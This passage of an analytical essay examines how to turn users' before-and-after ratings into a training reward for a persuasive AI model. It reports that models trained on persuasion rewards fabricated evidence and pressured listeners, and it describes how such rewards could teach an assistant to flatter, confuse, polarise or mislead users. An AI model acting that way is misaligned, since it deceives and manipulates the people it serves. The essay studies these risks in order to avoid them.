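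Ratings can be wrong too. Jordan and colleagues point out that a coarse answer scale can miss a small shift in view. A rating can also vary when someone's view has not changed, and that person is then right to report no change. So faulty memory does not explain every mismatch between ratings and reported changes. Still, a developer who rewarded claimed changes would, more often than not, be rewarding changes that the ratings do not show. Users also learn from the question that the developer hopes to find a change.

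### Does the first question distort the second answer?

Asking twice has its own drawback, because the first question may affect the second answer. A user who remembers answering 30 may stay close to 30 to look consistent, which would make a real change look smaller than it was. Or the first question may start the user thinking about rents, which would make the conversation have more effect than it otherwise would.

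Clifford and colleagues tested for this by running the same experiments with and without a first question. In all six studies, the two designs tended to give the same results, and asking twice made the estimates considerably more precise. Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that within four years, 83 peer-reviewed studies had cited the finding to justify asking twice.

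Jordan and colleagues then repeated the test with 13,163 people. They ran six experiments in each of three samples, which gave 18 comparisons between people who answered once and people who answered twice. In 16 of these comparisons, the experimental effect was smaller among those who answered twice.

Their foreign-aid experiment comes closest to a persuasive conversation, because it gives people a fact. Some respondents read that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget. Reading this raised support for aid spending, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the following amounts.

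| Sample | Asked only afterwards | Asked before and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited at random from US households | 0.089 | 0.065 |
| First volunteer panel (Prolific) | 0.111 | 0.068 |
| Second volunteer panel (Lucid) | 0.063 | 0.056 |

Across all 18 comparisons, asking twice reduced the effect by 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). This pooled figure comes from the team's February 2025 draft. Their 2026 article, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, describes "consistent attenuation" in the same number of respondents. In both versions, the team still favours asking twice in most or many applications, because the gain in precision usually outweighs a modest bias.

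The two teams disagree less than it seems. Only five of the 16 reductions were statistically significant on their own, so six smaller studies could easily have failed to find one. *Evaluating Methods for Examining the Relative Persuasiveness of Policy Arguments* is harder to reconcile with these reductions, because it reports two survey experiments in which asking twice produced larger effects. It suggests that a second question lets people revise their view. People who have discussed rent caps for ten minutes might do that, or they might stick to their first answer. The experiments by Jordan and colleagues used brief texts and changes of wording, so applying their 20% to a long conversation is a guess.

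If the reduction were the same percentage for everyone, it would do little harm to a training reward. A change of 25 points would become 20 and a change of 10 would become 8, so the conversation that changed the belief more would still score higher. The reduction would do more harm if it varied between users. In an exploratory analysis, Jordan and colleagues found a reduction of 54% among people who correctly described whether their answers had moved, and of only 2% among everyone else. Perhaps attentive people remember their first answer and feel bound by it. The researchers warn that the way they divided people could have produced this pattern by itself. If the pattern is real, the reward would most understate belief change among the users who were paying the most attention.

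A control group does not solve this problem. Let τ be the true effect of the conversation on the follow-up answer. Let b₁ be the effect of having answered the baseline question among users who discussed the topic, and b₀ the same effect in the control group. Comparing the two groups gives

τ + (b₁ − b₀)

If the baseline question shifts both groups equally, the last two terms cancel. But a wish to look consistent can only hold back people who would otherwise have changed their answers, and most of them are in the first group. Then b₁ has the opposite sign to the effect of the conversation, b₀ is close to zero, and the estimate is too small.

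Liu and Zhang derive a similar formula for experiments in which every person receives two treatments in turn. They also show that a check for this kind of distortion can easily fail. They took data from one of the studies by Clifford and colleagues, in which the effect was about 0.28 points on a three-point scale, and subtracted 0.20 points from one group's second answers. The standard test did not detect the change. If a developer runs a trial in which some users skip the baseline question, and finds no significant difference in their follow-up answers, that is weak evidence that the baseline is harmless unless the trial is very large. Liu and Zhang still endorse repeated questions, provided that researchers report how large a distortion would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

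Putting filler between the two questions doesn't seem to help. In the surveys by Jordan and colleagues, each extra item between them made the measured effect about 1.4% smaller, which they regard as negligible. If the usual advice were right, the effect would have grown. However, the gaps lasted only minutes, and the result may differ with a gap of days.

A developer also can't count on users being different from regular survey-takers. The average reduction was 22% in the sample recruited at random, whose typical member had taken only two other surveys in the past month. It was 15% and 16% in the two volunteer panels, whose members take many more surveys, and the differences between samples were not significant.

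Haaland and colleagues mention two ways to reduce the first answer's influence on the second. One is to ask the second question in a different format. For a reward, this would probably do more harm than good, since the "welfare" experiment showed how much wording can change answers. The other is to ask afterwards about a related outcome, and the consequence item from the previous section is already such a question.

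### Answering to please

A *demand effect* is a change in answers caused by the respondent's guess at what the asker wants to hear. Asking through a separate channel, such as a form, may not remove it, because users can still want to please the developer or help the assistant.

Haaland, König and colleagues (2024) review the evidence from survey research in *Information Experiments* and conclude that demand effects may be small in online surveys, at least on some subjects. When researchers ask participants what a study was for, the guesses are usually vague and varied, which suggests that participants would have trouble giving the answers a researcher wants.

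This reassurance applies poorly to an AI assistant. A user who has just heard ten minutes of argument that rent caps shrink the market can easily guess which answer would count as a success, while a control user who chatted about dogs has no basis for a guess. Haaland and colleagues say that demand effects remain a concern when the treatment leads some participants to form different guesses from others. Subtracting the control group's change does not remove this effect.

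Training could also make the demand effect grow. In an experiment, nothing optimizes the size of the effect, but under a reward, conversations that leave users eager to please score higher, so the assistant may learn to be endearing or to sound as though a great deal depends on the user's answer.

Haaland and Roth introduced a remedy for survey research called the *obfuscated follow-up*. Researchers contact the same participants again with what looks like an independent study. It contains no treatment, so the treatment and control groups see identical pages and have no reason to guess differently about its purpose. The method loses its value if participants notice the connection between the studies, so the 2024 review recommends using a different consent form and layout to hide it.

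The follow-up has to repeat the baseline statement word for word, which makes its purpose hard to hide. Users will recognise a sentence that summarises their own view. A statement from a prewritten set, mixed with others on unrelated subjects, is less noticeable, particularly after some time has passed.

Consent is also a problem, because people using an assistant, unlike those who join a research panel, haven't agreed to let its developer pose as a stranger. A milder disguise seems defensible. When users sign up, the developer tells them plainly that it will sometimes survey their opinions, that some surveys relate to earlier conversations, and that it uses the answers to train the assistant. Anyone can decline. The developer can then leave out of the forms which statement matters without lying to anyone.

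Haaland and colleagues discuss several other precautions. Anonymity reduces the temptation to give answers that please, but a developer has to match each answer to a conversation, so the nearest substitute is to store answers under a random code and assure users that the assistant never sees them. Some researchers pay participants for accurate answers, which requires a fact to check the answers against. A developer could do this for a statement about what a particular published study found, but hardly for a general claim about rent caps.

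A *demand treatment* is more useful because it measures how much a hint about the desired answer changes users' ratings. Just before the follow-up question, a small random group of users reads that the developer expects people to agree more after their conversation, and another group reads that it expects them to agree less. If the average ratings are 51 and 49, the hint has little influence. If they are 60 and 42, a change of 15 points in other users could mostly reflect a wish to please. The developer should keep these users' answers out of the reward and repeat the exercise with each new version of the assistant. If the gap widens, conversations may be making users more compliant.

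### A specimen questionnaire

The forms below place one statement about rent caps between two on other subjects. The extra statements make it less obvious which one matters. They also serve as a small check on each user, because the conversation doesn't cover them. If all three ratings rise by 10 points, the likely cause is the user's mood or a new way of using the scale. A developer who wants to draw the housing statement from a set of three would write two more about housing.

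The answer line starts without a marker so that it doesn't suggest a number. Both forms include a sentence about repeated statements, because Haaland and colleagues note that asking the same question twice can confuse people who have received no new information in between. Neither form mentions the conversation or asks whether anything has changed.

The app shows the baseline form before the user's first message:

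> **Your views on a few subjects**
>
> This form comes from our survey team. The assistant cannot see your answers, now or later. You may skip any statement.
>
> You may see the same statement more than once. Please answer with what you think now.
>
> Click anywhere on the line, from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).
>
> 1. Secondary schools should start lessons at 10 a.m.
>
> 2. Rent caps reduce the number of homes to let within ten years.
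>
> *The note from the previous section appears here, with the definition of rent caps and what to compare.*
>
> 3. National museums should be free for visitors from abroad.

The survey system shows the follow-up form at the time it fixed beforehand, on a page that the assistant cannot open. The second page appears only after the system has saved the ratings, so the question there cannot affect them:

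> **Page 1**
>
> *This page repeats the heading, instructions, answer line, statements and note from the first form, with the same wording and order.*
>
> **Page 2**
>
> 4. What do you think this survey is for? A few words are enough, and you may leave this blank.

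## Deciding how long to wait before asking again

Suppose the rent-cap user rates the fixed statement at 30 before the conversation, 55 right after it and 40 a month later. The measured change is 25 points at first and 10 after a month. A developer who asks only one follow-up question can measure only one of these changes, and has to decide beforehand which one to base the reward on.

### What happens during the wait

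Some of the 25 points may never have reflected belief, which is a reason to wait. The user may have changed their answer partly out of courtesy, which a separate form doesn't fully prevent. An argument can also seem conclusive until the user thinks of a reply, perhaps after the conversation ends. A delay gives both effects time to wear off.

Waiting also gives the user time to forget their baseline answer, so they are less tempted to stay close to it. Waiting can therefore raise the measured change as well as lower it.

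Politeness may not fade with time. Costello, Rabb and colleagues contacted their participants again after one to two months and consider it implausible that anyone would still remember what the researchers had hoped to find, but they did not test this. Their participants also talked to the chatbot only once, whereas a user may talk to the same assistant every day of the month, and seeing the form may remind the user of the conversation. A developer who uses a delayed question should repeat the demand treatment from the previous section when asking it.

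Other things can change the user's belief during the wait. If a newspaper reports that rental listings collapsed in a city with a new rent cap, ratings may rise even among people who never discussed the subject with the assistant. A control group shows this rise if its members answer on the same dates and after the same delay. The user may also discuss rents with a friend, a landlord or the assistant. The reward for the first conversation then depends partly on the later ones.

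A delay also gives the assistant more ways to influence the measured belief. If its reward depends on what users think in a month, training may favour conversations that send them to a one-sided newsletter or discourage them from talking to people who disagree. These tactics have no time to work if users are asked immediately after the conversation.

Finally, people forget. The rent-cap user's rating may have dropped from 55 to 40 because they forgot the evidence, because they found a good counterargument, or because they had added 15 points to the earlier rating out of courtesy. The three ratings are the same in each case, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

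### How much of the change lasts

In the first of their three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. If the rent-cap user kept the same share of an initial rise from 30 to 55, their answer after a month would be 39 to 41, so the invented answer of 40 is in line with this result.

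*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for a harder subject, the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for one of them. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking with a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking with a pro-Harris one.

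The researchers estimated that 34% of the change remained more than a month later (95% confidence interval 23% to 44%). The estimate falls to 25% if the 16% of participants who did not return went back to their original views.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) treat the third of the shift that survived as evidence against the suspicion that such shifts are volatile and inconsequential. But a reward based on the immediate answers would still have gone mostly to change that disappeared within weeks. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Users who come to an assistant for help with their thinking may be less on their guard, and it is hard to guess whether their changes would last longer.

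The 2024 conspiracy study gave a very different result. In their first experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants to rate the same summary of their theory again after 10 days and after two months. The immediate effect of almost 17 points had not faded significantly at either date. They estimated the change between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up at 0.03 points, with a margin of about 2.3 points either way. Even assuming that the 14% who did not complete the follow-up had returned to their starting belief, an effect of 12.7 points remained.

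These figures, too, predate the correction to the study's data. In 2026 *Science* also attached an expression of concern to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the screening criteria in the paper differed from those in its analysis code, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The abstract in their corrected data archive still reports an effect after two months.

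The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The article, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, does not mention whether they repeated the two-month follow-up, which is the part relevant to deciding how long to wait.

### Why the conspiracy result may differ

None of these studies tests why one change lasts and another fades, but they differ in several ways that could matter.

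One possible explanation for the difference is what participants heard afterwards. The American voters went back to a presidential campaign, where advertisements, news and relatives pulled them towards their old preference every day. Someone who has stopped believing a decades-old conspiracy theory may hear nothing more about it for two months. If this explanation is right, a change in belief about rent caps would last through a quiet month but fade during a local fight over housing.

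How long a belief change lasts may also depend on the kind of statement. A conspiracy theory makes a factual claim, and one decisive piece of evidence can remove the main reason for believing it. Support for a candidate or policy rests on many considerations, and the conversation may have drawn the participant's attention to a few of them only temporarily. The rent-cap statement is a factual prediction, so it is closer to a conspiracy theory, but the evidence on it is much less one-sided than the evidence on whether the moon landing was faked.

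The persuading model in the conspiracy study also received each participant's reasons for the belief and could answer them directly. This is a weaker candidate, because similar information added less than half a point to the average immediate effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But those experiments dealt with policy opinions, and an immediate effect may not predict a lasting one.

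The later experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings can't show how long belief in the original statement stayed down, because their follow-ups covered other events and other conspiracy theories. They might otherwise have helped to answer that question, since the theories about the shootings were new and in the news.

### The persistence regression

The obvious way to measure what lasts is to compare the treatment and control groups again after the delay. Lin and colleagues obtained their 34% by another method, a regression on each participant's three answers. Let Y₀ be the baseline answer, Y₁ the immediate follow-up and Y₂ the delayed one. The regression fits

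Y₂ − Y₀ = a + b(Y₁ − Y₀) + cY₀ + error

and the coefficient b is the estimate of persistence. Take two participants with the same baseline answer, one of whom moved 10 points further than the other during the conversation. If b is 0.34, the first will on average be 3.4 points ahead at the delayed follow-up. If b is 1, the whole 10-point lead remains, and if b is 0, none of it does.

This regression has more statistical power than a simple comparison of groups, which can easily miss an effect that has faded to a small size after some participants have left. Lin and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of effect size, persistence, sample size and variability. The regression detected persistence in 85% of them, while the comparison of groups found a significant difference at follow-up in 41%.

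However, b is not a causal effect. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots, but not to how far they moved. People who moved a long way may have been different from the start. Perhaps they were already drifting towards the other candidate and would have continued without the conversation.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. They argue that a confounder would have to affect the second and third answers but not the first, which is unlikely when only about eight minutes separate the first two. But an inaccurate baseline answer produces the same pattern. Suppose the rent-cap user's real opinion is 40, but they carelessly click on 30, then answer 40 after the conversation and again a month later. The record would show a 10-point change that fully persisted, even though their belief never moved.

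This problem could be large. If nobody's belief changes and the three ratings only fluctuate randomly, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.8 between any two of them, the regression gives b = 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. That looks like substantial persistence of a change that never happened. Lin and colleagues include the baseline answer in the regression to guard against statistical artefacts, but here that only lowers b from 0.50 to 0.44. Their simulations could not reveal the problem because they included no random fluctuation in the first two answers, so every difference between those answers was a real effect of the treatment.

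Even so, the American result may not be an artefact. Wobble inflates b more when it makes up more of the movement between the first two answers, and people may rate two famous candidates quite steadily. Comparing the groups directly also gives a similar figure, 26% of the original effect remaining, but that estimate is not significantly different from zero.

Participants' voting intentions show how much the two methods can differ. Right after the conversation, those who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.2 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Trump than those who had talked with the pro-Harris one. The regression estimates persistence at 0.63, which would leave a difference of 1.4 points. A month later the difference was 0.04 points, with a margin of about 2.6 either way, so the data are consistent with both a 1.4-point difference and no difference. For the intention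 to vote for Harris, the regression estimates persistence at 0.50, but the difference between the groups fell only from 3.1 points to 3.0.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues used the same regression in the Kirk experiment to see whether the change had spread to beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, and estimated that 12% of it had. Yet participants who had the debunking conversation were no less inclined than the others to see a conspiracy behind the attack (a difference of 0.46 points, with a margin of about 2.8). The researchers describe the regression results as only suggestive. They also found no significant difference in b between the two groups, as one would expect if b picks up movement from any source, including wobble.

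A developer can use b to notice that one version of an assistant produces less durable change than another, but b can't replace the delayed question. Multiplying every immediate change by 0.34 would turn 25 points into 8.5 and 10 points into 3.4, leaving the conversations ranked in the same order.

### Immediate, delayed or both

The developer can ask the follow-up question immediately, after a delay, or both. The table shows what each schedule records for the rent-cap user.

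| Schedule | Measured change | Failure it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate only | 25 | The user conceded in the chat, but their rating stayed put | Whether the change fades |
| Delayed only | 10 | Little or no change remains by the later date | Whether the change faded or never happened |
| Both | 25, then 10 | The rating moved at first and then slipped back | Whether the first follow-up influenced the second |

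Asking right after the conversation is enough to detect when someone agreed only because they were tired of arguing, but not when an assistant has learned to produce agreement that fades by the end of the day. If the question is asked later, that assistant loses most of its reward, but the developer can't tell from the low score whether its arguments never persuaded the person or did so only briefly, and those problems need different fixes.

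The delayed question can also detect a *sleeper effect*, a change that appears only later. A user might answer 30 right after the conversation and 45 after thinking it over for a week. The conversation would count as a failure if the reward used only the immediate answer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues looked for sleeper effects in the Kirk follow-up and found no significant ones.

Asking at both times shows how a user's belief changes over time, but a user who remembers answering 55 may give a similar answer later to be consistent, which makes the change look more durable than it is. The developer can check for this by sending both questions to a random minority of users and only the delayed question to the rest. If the minority's delayed answers are higher on average, the earlier question is raising them.

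The evidence covers delays of 10 days, about a month and two months. It doesn't show whether political opinions revert over several weeks or mostly on the first evening. A developer can find out by randomly assigning users to a delay of an hour, a day, a week or a month and asking each user once.

The best delay for a reward is the shortest one that ranks conversations in the same order as a longer delay would. Suppose one version of the assistant moves users 12 points immediately but only 3 after a month, while another moves them 8 points immediately and 6 after a month. An immediate reward would favour the first version, even though the second has the larger lasting effect. If the second version is already ahead after a day, there is little reason to wait longer, because each extra week loses users, delays training and shrinks the effect, so detecting it takes more answers. Until a developer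 has such data, a week seems a reasonable guess.

### Lasting is not the same as well founded

A change of mind that lasts a month can still be a mistake. Suppose the assistant told the rent-cap user that a city lost half its rented homes after introducing a cap, but the figure was invented. The user has no reason to doubt it and may remember it for years because a striking number is easy to retain, whereas they may forget a careful summary of mixed evidence within days.

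In the American election experiment, one pro-Harris message stated that Harris supported Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan that she no longer backed in her 2024 campaign. An AI fact-checker gave the message 25 out of 100 for accuracy. If a participant warmed to Harris because of that message and still felt the same a month later, both the persistence regression and a delayed reward would count the shift as lasting.

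## Turning two answers into a reward

Suppose the rent-cap user rates the fixed statement at 30 before the conversation and at 40 in the follow-up. The training algorithm needs a single number. The developer can compute one from these two answers in several ways, and each would teach the assistant something different.

In the formulas below, B is the baseline answer and F is the follow-up answer. D is the direction that counts as success, +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. C is the average change in the control group, here a rise of 4 points. T is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The accuracy formula uses answers divided by 100, so 30 becomes 0.3.

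| Reward | Formula | User goes from 30 to 40 | User goes from 30 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change towards a chosen side | D(F − B), with D = +1 | +10 | −10 |
| Size of change | F − B, ignoring the sign | +10 | +10 |
| Change beyond the control group's | D(F − B − C), with D = +1 | +6 | −14 |
| Gain in accuracy | (B − T)² − (F − T)² | +0.13 if true, −0.07 if false | −0.15 if true, +0.05 if false |

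### Change towards a chosen side

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on this reward. The models played the prosecutor in cases taken from trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Another language model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The reward was the juror's final probability minus its starting probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

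Against a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 points for one model and from 37 to 86 for the other. Fabricated claims also increased from about one per case to more than six. Wei and colleagues found that misrepresented evidence and direct pressure ("I urge you to update your belief") were among the tactics that accompanied the largest shifts. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not favor it over the other tactics.

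It is unclear how far this result carries over to human users. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of language-model listener in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. On average, repeating that a proposition was true or false moved these listeners 8 and 10 points further, out of 100, than GPT-5's arguments did. People are probably harder to sway by repetition, so training on people might favour other tactics. But with either kind of listener, the persuader earns the same reward for convincing them of a false statement as for convincing them of a true one.

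A developer who doesn't want to pick a side can use a rule to choose which side the assistant argues. Moore and colleagues had the persuader support a proposition if the participant's first answer was 50 or lower and oppose it otherwise, which left every participant at least half the scale to move along. Used as a training reward, this rule would teach an assistant to argue people out of whatever they already believe. If one user rates the rent-cap statement at 30 and another rates it at 70, the assistant would push them in opposite directions, and one of them would be moving away from the truth.

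Choosing the side at random doesn't help either, because half the assignments will be to the wrong answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) assigned sides this way in an experiment reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker gave the assigned answer, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. A control group took the quiz alone and got 70.2% right. The table shows how far accuracy differed from that figure, in percentage points.

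| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |

The human persuaders were offered the same bonus in both roles, and they did as much harm in one as they did good in the other.

The quiz showed some sign that users learn to distrust an assistant that misleads them. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer and failed to shake someone's confidence in the right one, that person's rate of going along with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. But people can only notice they are being misled in this way when they already know the answer, and they often consult an assistant because they don't know it.

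The quiz also illustrates why the reward should subtract the baseline answer. The human persuaders' bonus depended only on the quiz taker's final answer. Since people working alone were right 70.2% of the time, a persuader assigned the right answer could usually expect the bonus without persuading anyone. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which describes training persuaders against a simulated listener, explains that rewarding the level of belief rather than the change "would pay the persuader for a receptiveness it did not create".

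### Movement in either direction

Rewarding the size of the change would teach the assistant to push each user whichever way is easier, even though the developer takes no side. The assistant earns 10 points whether the user goes from 30 to 40 or from 30 to 20. The rent-cap user already leans towards disagreeing, so telling them how right they are may bring them down to 20 with much less effort than raising them to 40. An assistant trained this way could learn to flatter users and make everyone's opinions more extreme.

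It could also learn to confuse people, since a user who no longer knows what to think may answer almost anything. Answers also vary from one occasion to the next without any influence from the assistant, and this formula would reward that variation because it ignores the sign of the change. The formula is a poor training target, though a developer might still use it to find conversations worth reading.

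### Subtracting the control group's change

When the control group's answers rise by 4 points on average, the rent-cap user's 10-point change earns the assistant only 6.

Under many training algorithms, subtracting the starting belief has no effect when it is the same for every conversation being compared. These algorithms compare each conversation's reward with the group's average and reinforce the conversations above it. If two conversations earn 10 and 2, subtracting 4 from both gives 6 and −2, which are still 8 points apart, so the algorithm learns the same thing. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* compares conversations that all begin with the same listener in the same state, so the starting belief cancels out there too. A developer can't return a person to an earlier state, so human users in the same group will have different starting beliefs, and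 subtracting each user's own does affect training.

The control group becomes useful for training when a group of conversations covers several statements. Suppose one conversation moves a user 10 points on rent caps, where control users rose by 4, and another moves a user 8 points on school hours, where control users didn't move. Subtracting the control group's change gives the rent-cap conversation a reward of 6 and the school-hours conversation a reward of 8. Without that correction, the rent-cap conversation would get the higher reward, and an assistant would get extra credit for conversations on whatever subject was in the news.

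The drift may also depend on where people start, since someone at 95 has little room to rise. It is therefore better to compare the rent-cap user with control users who also started near 30. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compare whole groups in a similar way in their study of AI and human persuaders. Their statistical model estimates the final rating while adjusting for the initial rating, the issue and the number of conversations the person has already had. A developer could fit a similar model to control users, predict the follow-up answer of someone who began at 30, and reward the assistant for the difference between the user's actual answer and the prediction.

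This comparison only removes changes that would have happened anyway, however carefully the developer makes it. If the assistant persuaded the rent-cap user with an invented statistic, it would still earn 6 points.

### Rewarding accuracy

The *Brier score* is the squared distance between a probability and the truth, so a lower score is better. If the rent-cap statement is true, the user's score improves from (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and the assistant earns the difference, 0.13. If the statement is false, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.16, and the assistant loses 0.07.

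Of the four formulas, only this one distinguishes learning from being misled, because it includes the truth as a separate input, T. The others use only people's answers, and a user who has learned something true can give exactly the same two answers as one who has come to believe something false. Even with T, the formula doesn't measure whether the assistant used accurate claims to bring the user closer to the truth.

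Because the score squares the distance, the assistant earns more for the same shift toward the truth when the user starts further from it. On a true statement, moving someone from 30 to 40 earns 0.13, while moving someone from 80 to 90 earns 0.03.

Squaring also discourages overselling. Suppose the evidence makes a statement 70% likely, so that about seven in ten statements with similar evidence turn out to be true. The assistant talks to many users who begin at 30. Its average reward depends on where it leaves them:

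| Follow-up answer | Average gain in accuracy | Average number of points moved towards the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 70 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 28 |

With the Brier score, the assistant earns the most by bringing users to 70, the level the evidence supports. Pushing them to certainty earns no more than barely moving them. If the developer instead rewarded the number of points moved towards the truth, pushing users to certainty would earn the most, even though they would be wrong three times in ten.

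In general, if q is the probability that the statement is true, the average gain is

(B − q)² − (F − q)²

which is largest when F = q. This is an example of a *strictly proper* scoring rule. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) defines such a rule as one whose expected score is best only when the stated probabilities match the true ones, and notes that it encourages honest and calibrated forecasts. The logarithmic score is another standard example, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something true. Users can easily drag a slider to zero, so the Brier score is more practical.

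Scoring rules usually grade whoever states the probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for instance, presents them as a way to grade a language model's confidence in its own answers. Here the user states the probability and the assistant receives the reward, so the assistant has a reason to leave the user with well-founded confidence. The user gets no new reason to answer honestly, and can still give an answer meant to please the developer.

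If a developer wants to use the Brier score, both forms should ask how likely the statement is to be true, from 0% to 100%. An answer of 40 on a scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree" is not necessarily a 40% probability.

If the assistant already knows whether each training statement is true, it will earn the most reward by making users certain every time, and it may carry that habit over to subjects where certainty is unwarranted. Forecasts avoid this problem because nobody knows the answer during the conversation. Liu and colleagues included some in their quiz. For the topic of rent caps, a developer might use the statement "Fewer homes will be advertised to let in this city in December than in June" and compute the reward in December.

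### When nobody can supply the truth

The rent-cap statement has no agreed value of T. The evidence is mixed, and the statement is about what such laws usually do, so no single event will settle it. The developer can calculate both 0.13 and −0.07 but cannot decide which one the assistant should get.

One substitute for T is an expert estimate. If a panel of economists puts the probability at 60%, the developer can set T to 0.6, and the move from 30 to 40 earns 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. This avoids treating an uncertain claim as settled. But it trains the assistant to move users toward the panel's opinion even when the panel is wrong, and on a contested subject the panel's estimate may depend mostly on whom the developer invites.

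The developer could also use a narrower statement with a known answer, such as what a study of one city found. An assistant can learn something useful from this, but the user asked about rent caps in general, and learning what one study found might reasonably leave their wider view unchanged.

There may be nothing to substitute for T in a value question such as "Cities should cap rents". Moore and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. Most of their propositions were subjective, so it was difficult to pay participants for accuracy. Some philosophers think that moral claims can be true or false, but that doesn't tell a developer which ones are true.

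The other three formulas still produce a number for value questions, but it seems better to keep these questions out of the reward. An assistant trained to move people towards "Cities should cap rents" is a campaigner, and one trained to move them in either direction may become the flatterer described above. The developer can still score the factual claims behind a value question where there is an answer, and can survey users on the value question itself to find out whether the assistant is shifting their opinions as a side effect.

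### The user who rightly stays put

Suppose the rent-cap user hears the best arguments that caps reduce supply, thinks them through, finds them weaker than expected, and answers 30 again. This may be an excellent conversation, but three of the formulas give it a reward of zero, and the one that subtracts the control group's rise gives it −4. If the other conversations in the group earned 6 points on average, even a reward of zero counts as 6 points below average, and the algorithm will make conversations like this one less likely. Over time, the assistant would learn to keep pressing people who have good reasons for their views.

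The developer could add a reward for the model when a user's answer doesn't change, but the model could earn this most easily by saying nothing of interest. A user who ignored the arguments, or who spent the whole conversation discussing something else, also answers 30 twice.

Where the truth is known, comparing users who started in the same place solves part of the problem. If several users rate a false statement at 10, the conversations that leave them there get a reward of zero. If the assistant talks one in five of them up to 40, each of those conversations gets −0.15, and the group's average falls to −0.03. The conversations that left users at 10 are then 0.03 above average, so the algorithm reinforces them. The assistant gets credit for not misleading someone who was nearly right, and the developer doesn't need to add a special reward. If nobody in the group moves, the algorithm has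 no difference to learn from, but the assistant isn't penalized.

If nobody knows whether the statement is true, the developer can't tell whether the user was right not to change their mind, but can check whether the user understood the objection. The two forms could include a question with a known answer, such as which of four sentences describes the main argument that rent caps reduce supply. A user who gets it wrong before the conversation and right afterwards has learned something, whether or not their rating changed. The assistant might learn to drill users on the answer, so the developer would need many such questions and would have to keep them hidden from the assistant. Still, this is a better thing to reward than an unchanged rating, because the assistant can't earn the reward by saying nothing informative.

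### Paying people by measured change

A few researchers have used similar formulas to pay human persuaders. To compare people with AI, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters earned £30 an hour to research the issues and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They also received a bonus for each conversation of £15 times their effectiveness relative to the AI.

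The bonus averaged about £8.50 per conversation, or £159 per debater. This is roughly what we would expect if "relative effectiveness" means the debater's effect divided by the AI's, since the debaters moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Paying debaters relative to the AI has an advantage over paying a fixed sum per point, because it makes some allowance for how hard the issues are. A developer could similarly score a new version of an assistant against an older one on the same statements.

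The debaters had voted for the stances they expected to argue best, so their 8.3 points may overstate what they would have achieved on randomly drawn issues. The experiment can't show by how much, because the AI and the other human persuaders argued the same ten stances.

In this scheme, a bonus based on ratings before and after a conversation proved workable across about a thousand conversations. Whether it made the debaters more persuasive is unknown, because no group of debaters did the same task without it. Professional canvassers in the study received no such bonus and had an effect of 6.9 points. But they also earned £140 an hour and had different skills and preparation, so the gap between them and the debaters can't be attributed to the bonus.

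The debaters also could not learn from their results the way a trained model does. Their practice conversations gave them no feedback on how persuasive they had been. Before a second round, 43 of them saw for the first time how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said instead. They then made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). A training algorithm repeats this kind of adjustment after every batch of conversations, so the debaters' results after a few hours of coaching are weak evidence of what thousands of adjustments would do to an assistant.

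The bonuses also paid for change that mostly didn't last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues resurveyed the people who had been persuaded. Among those who replied, the effect of the human persuaders as a whole had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

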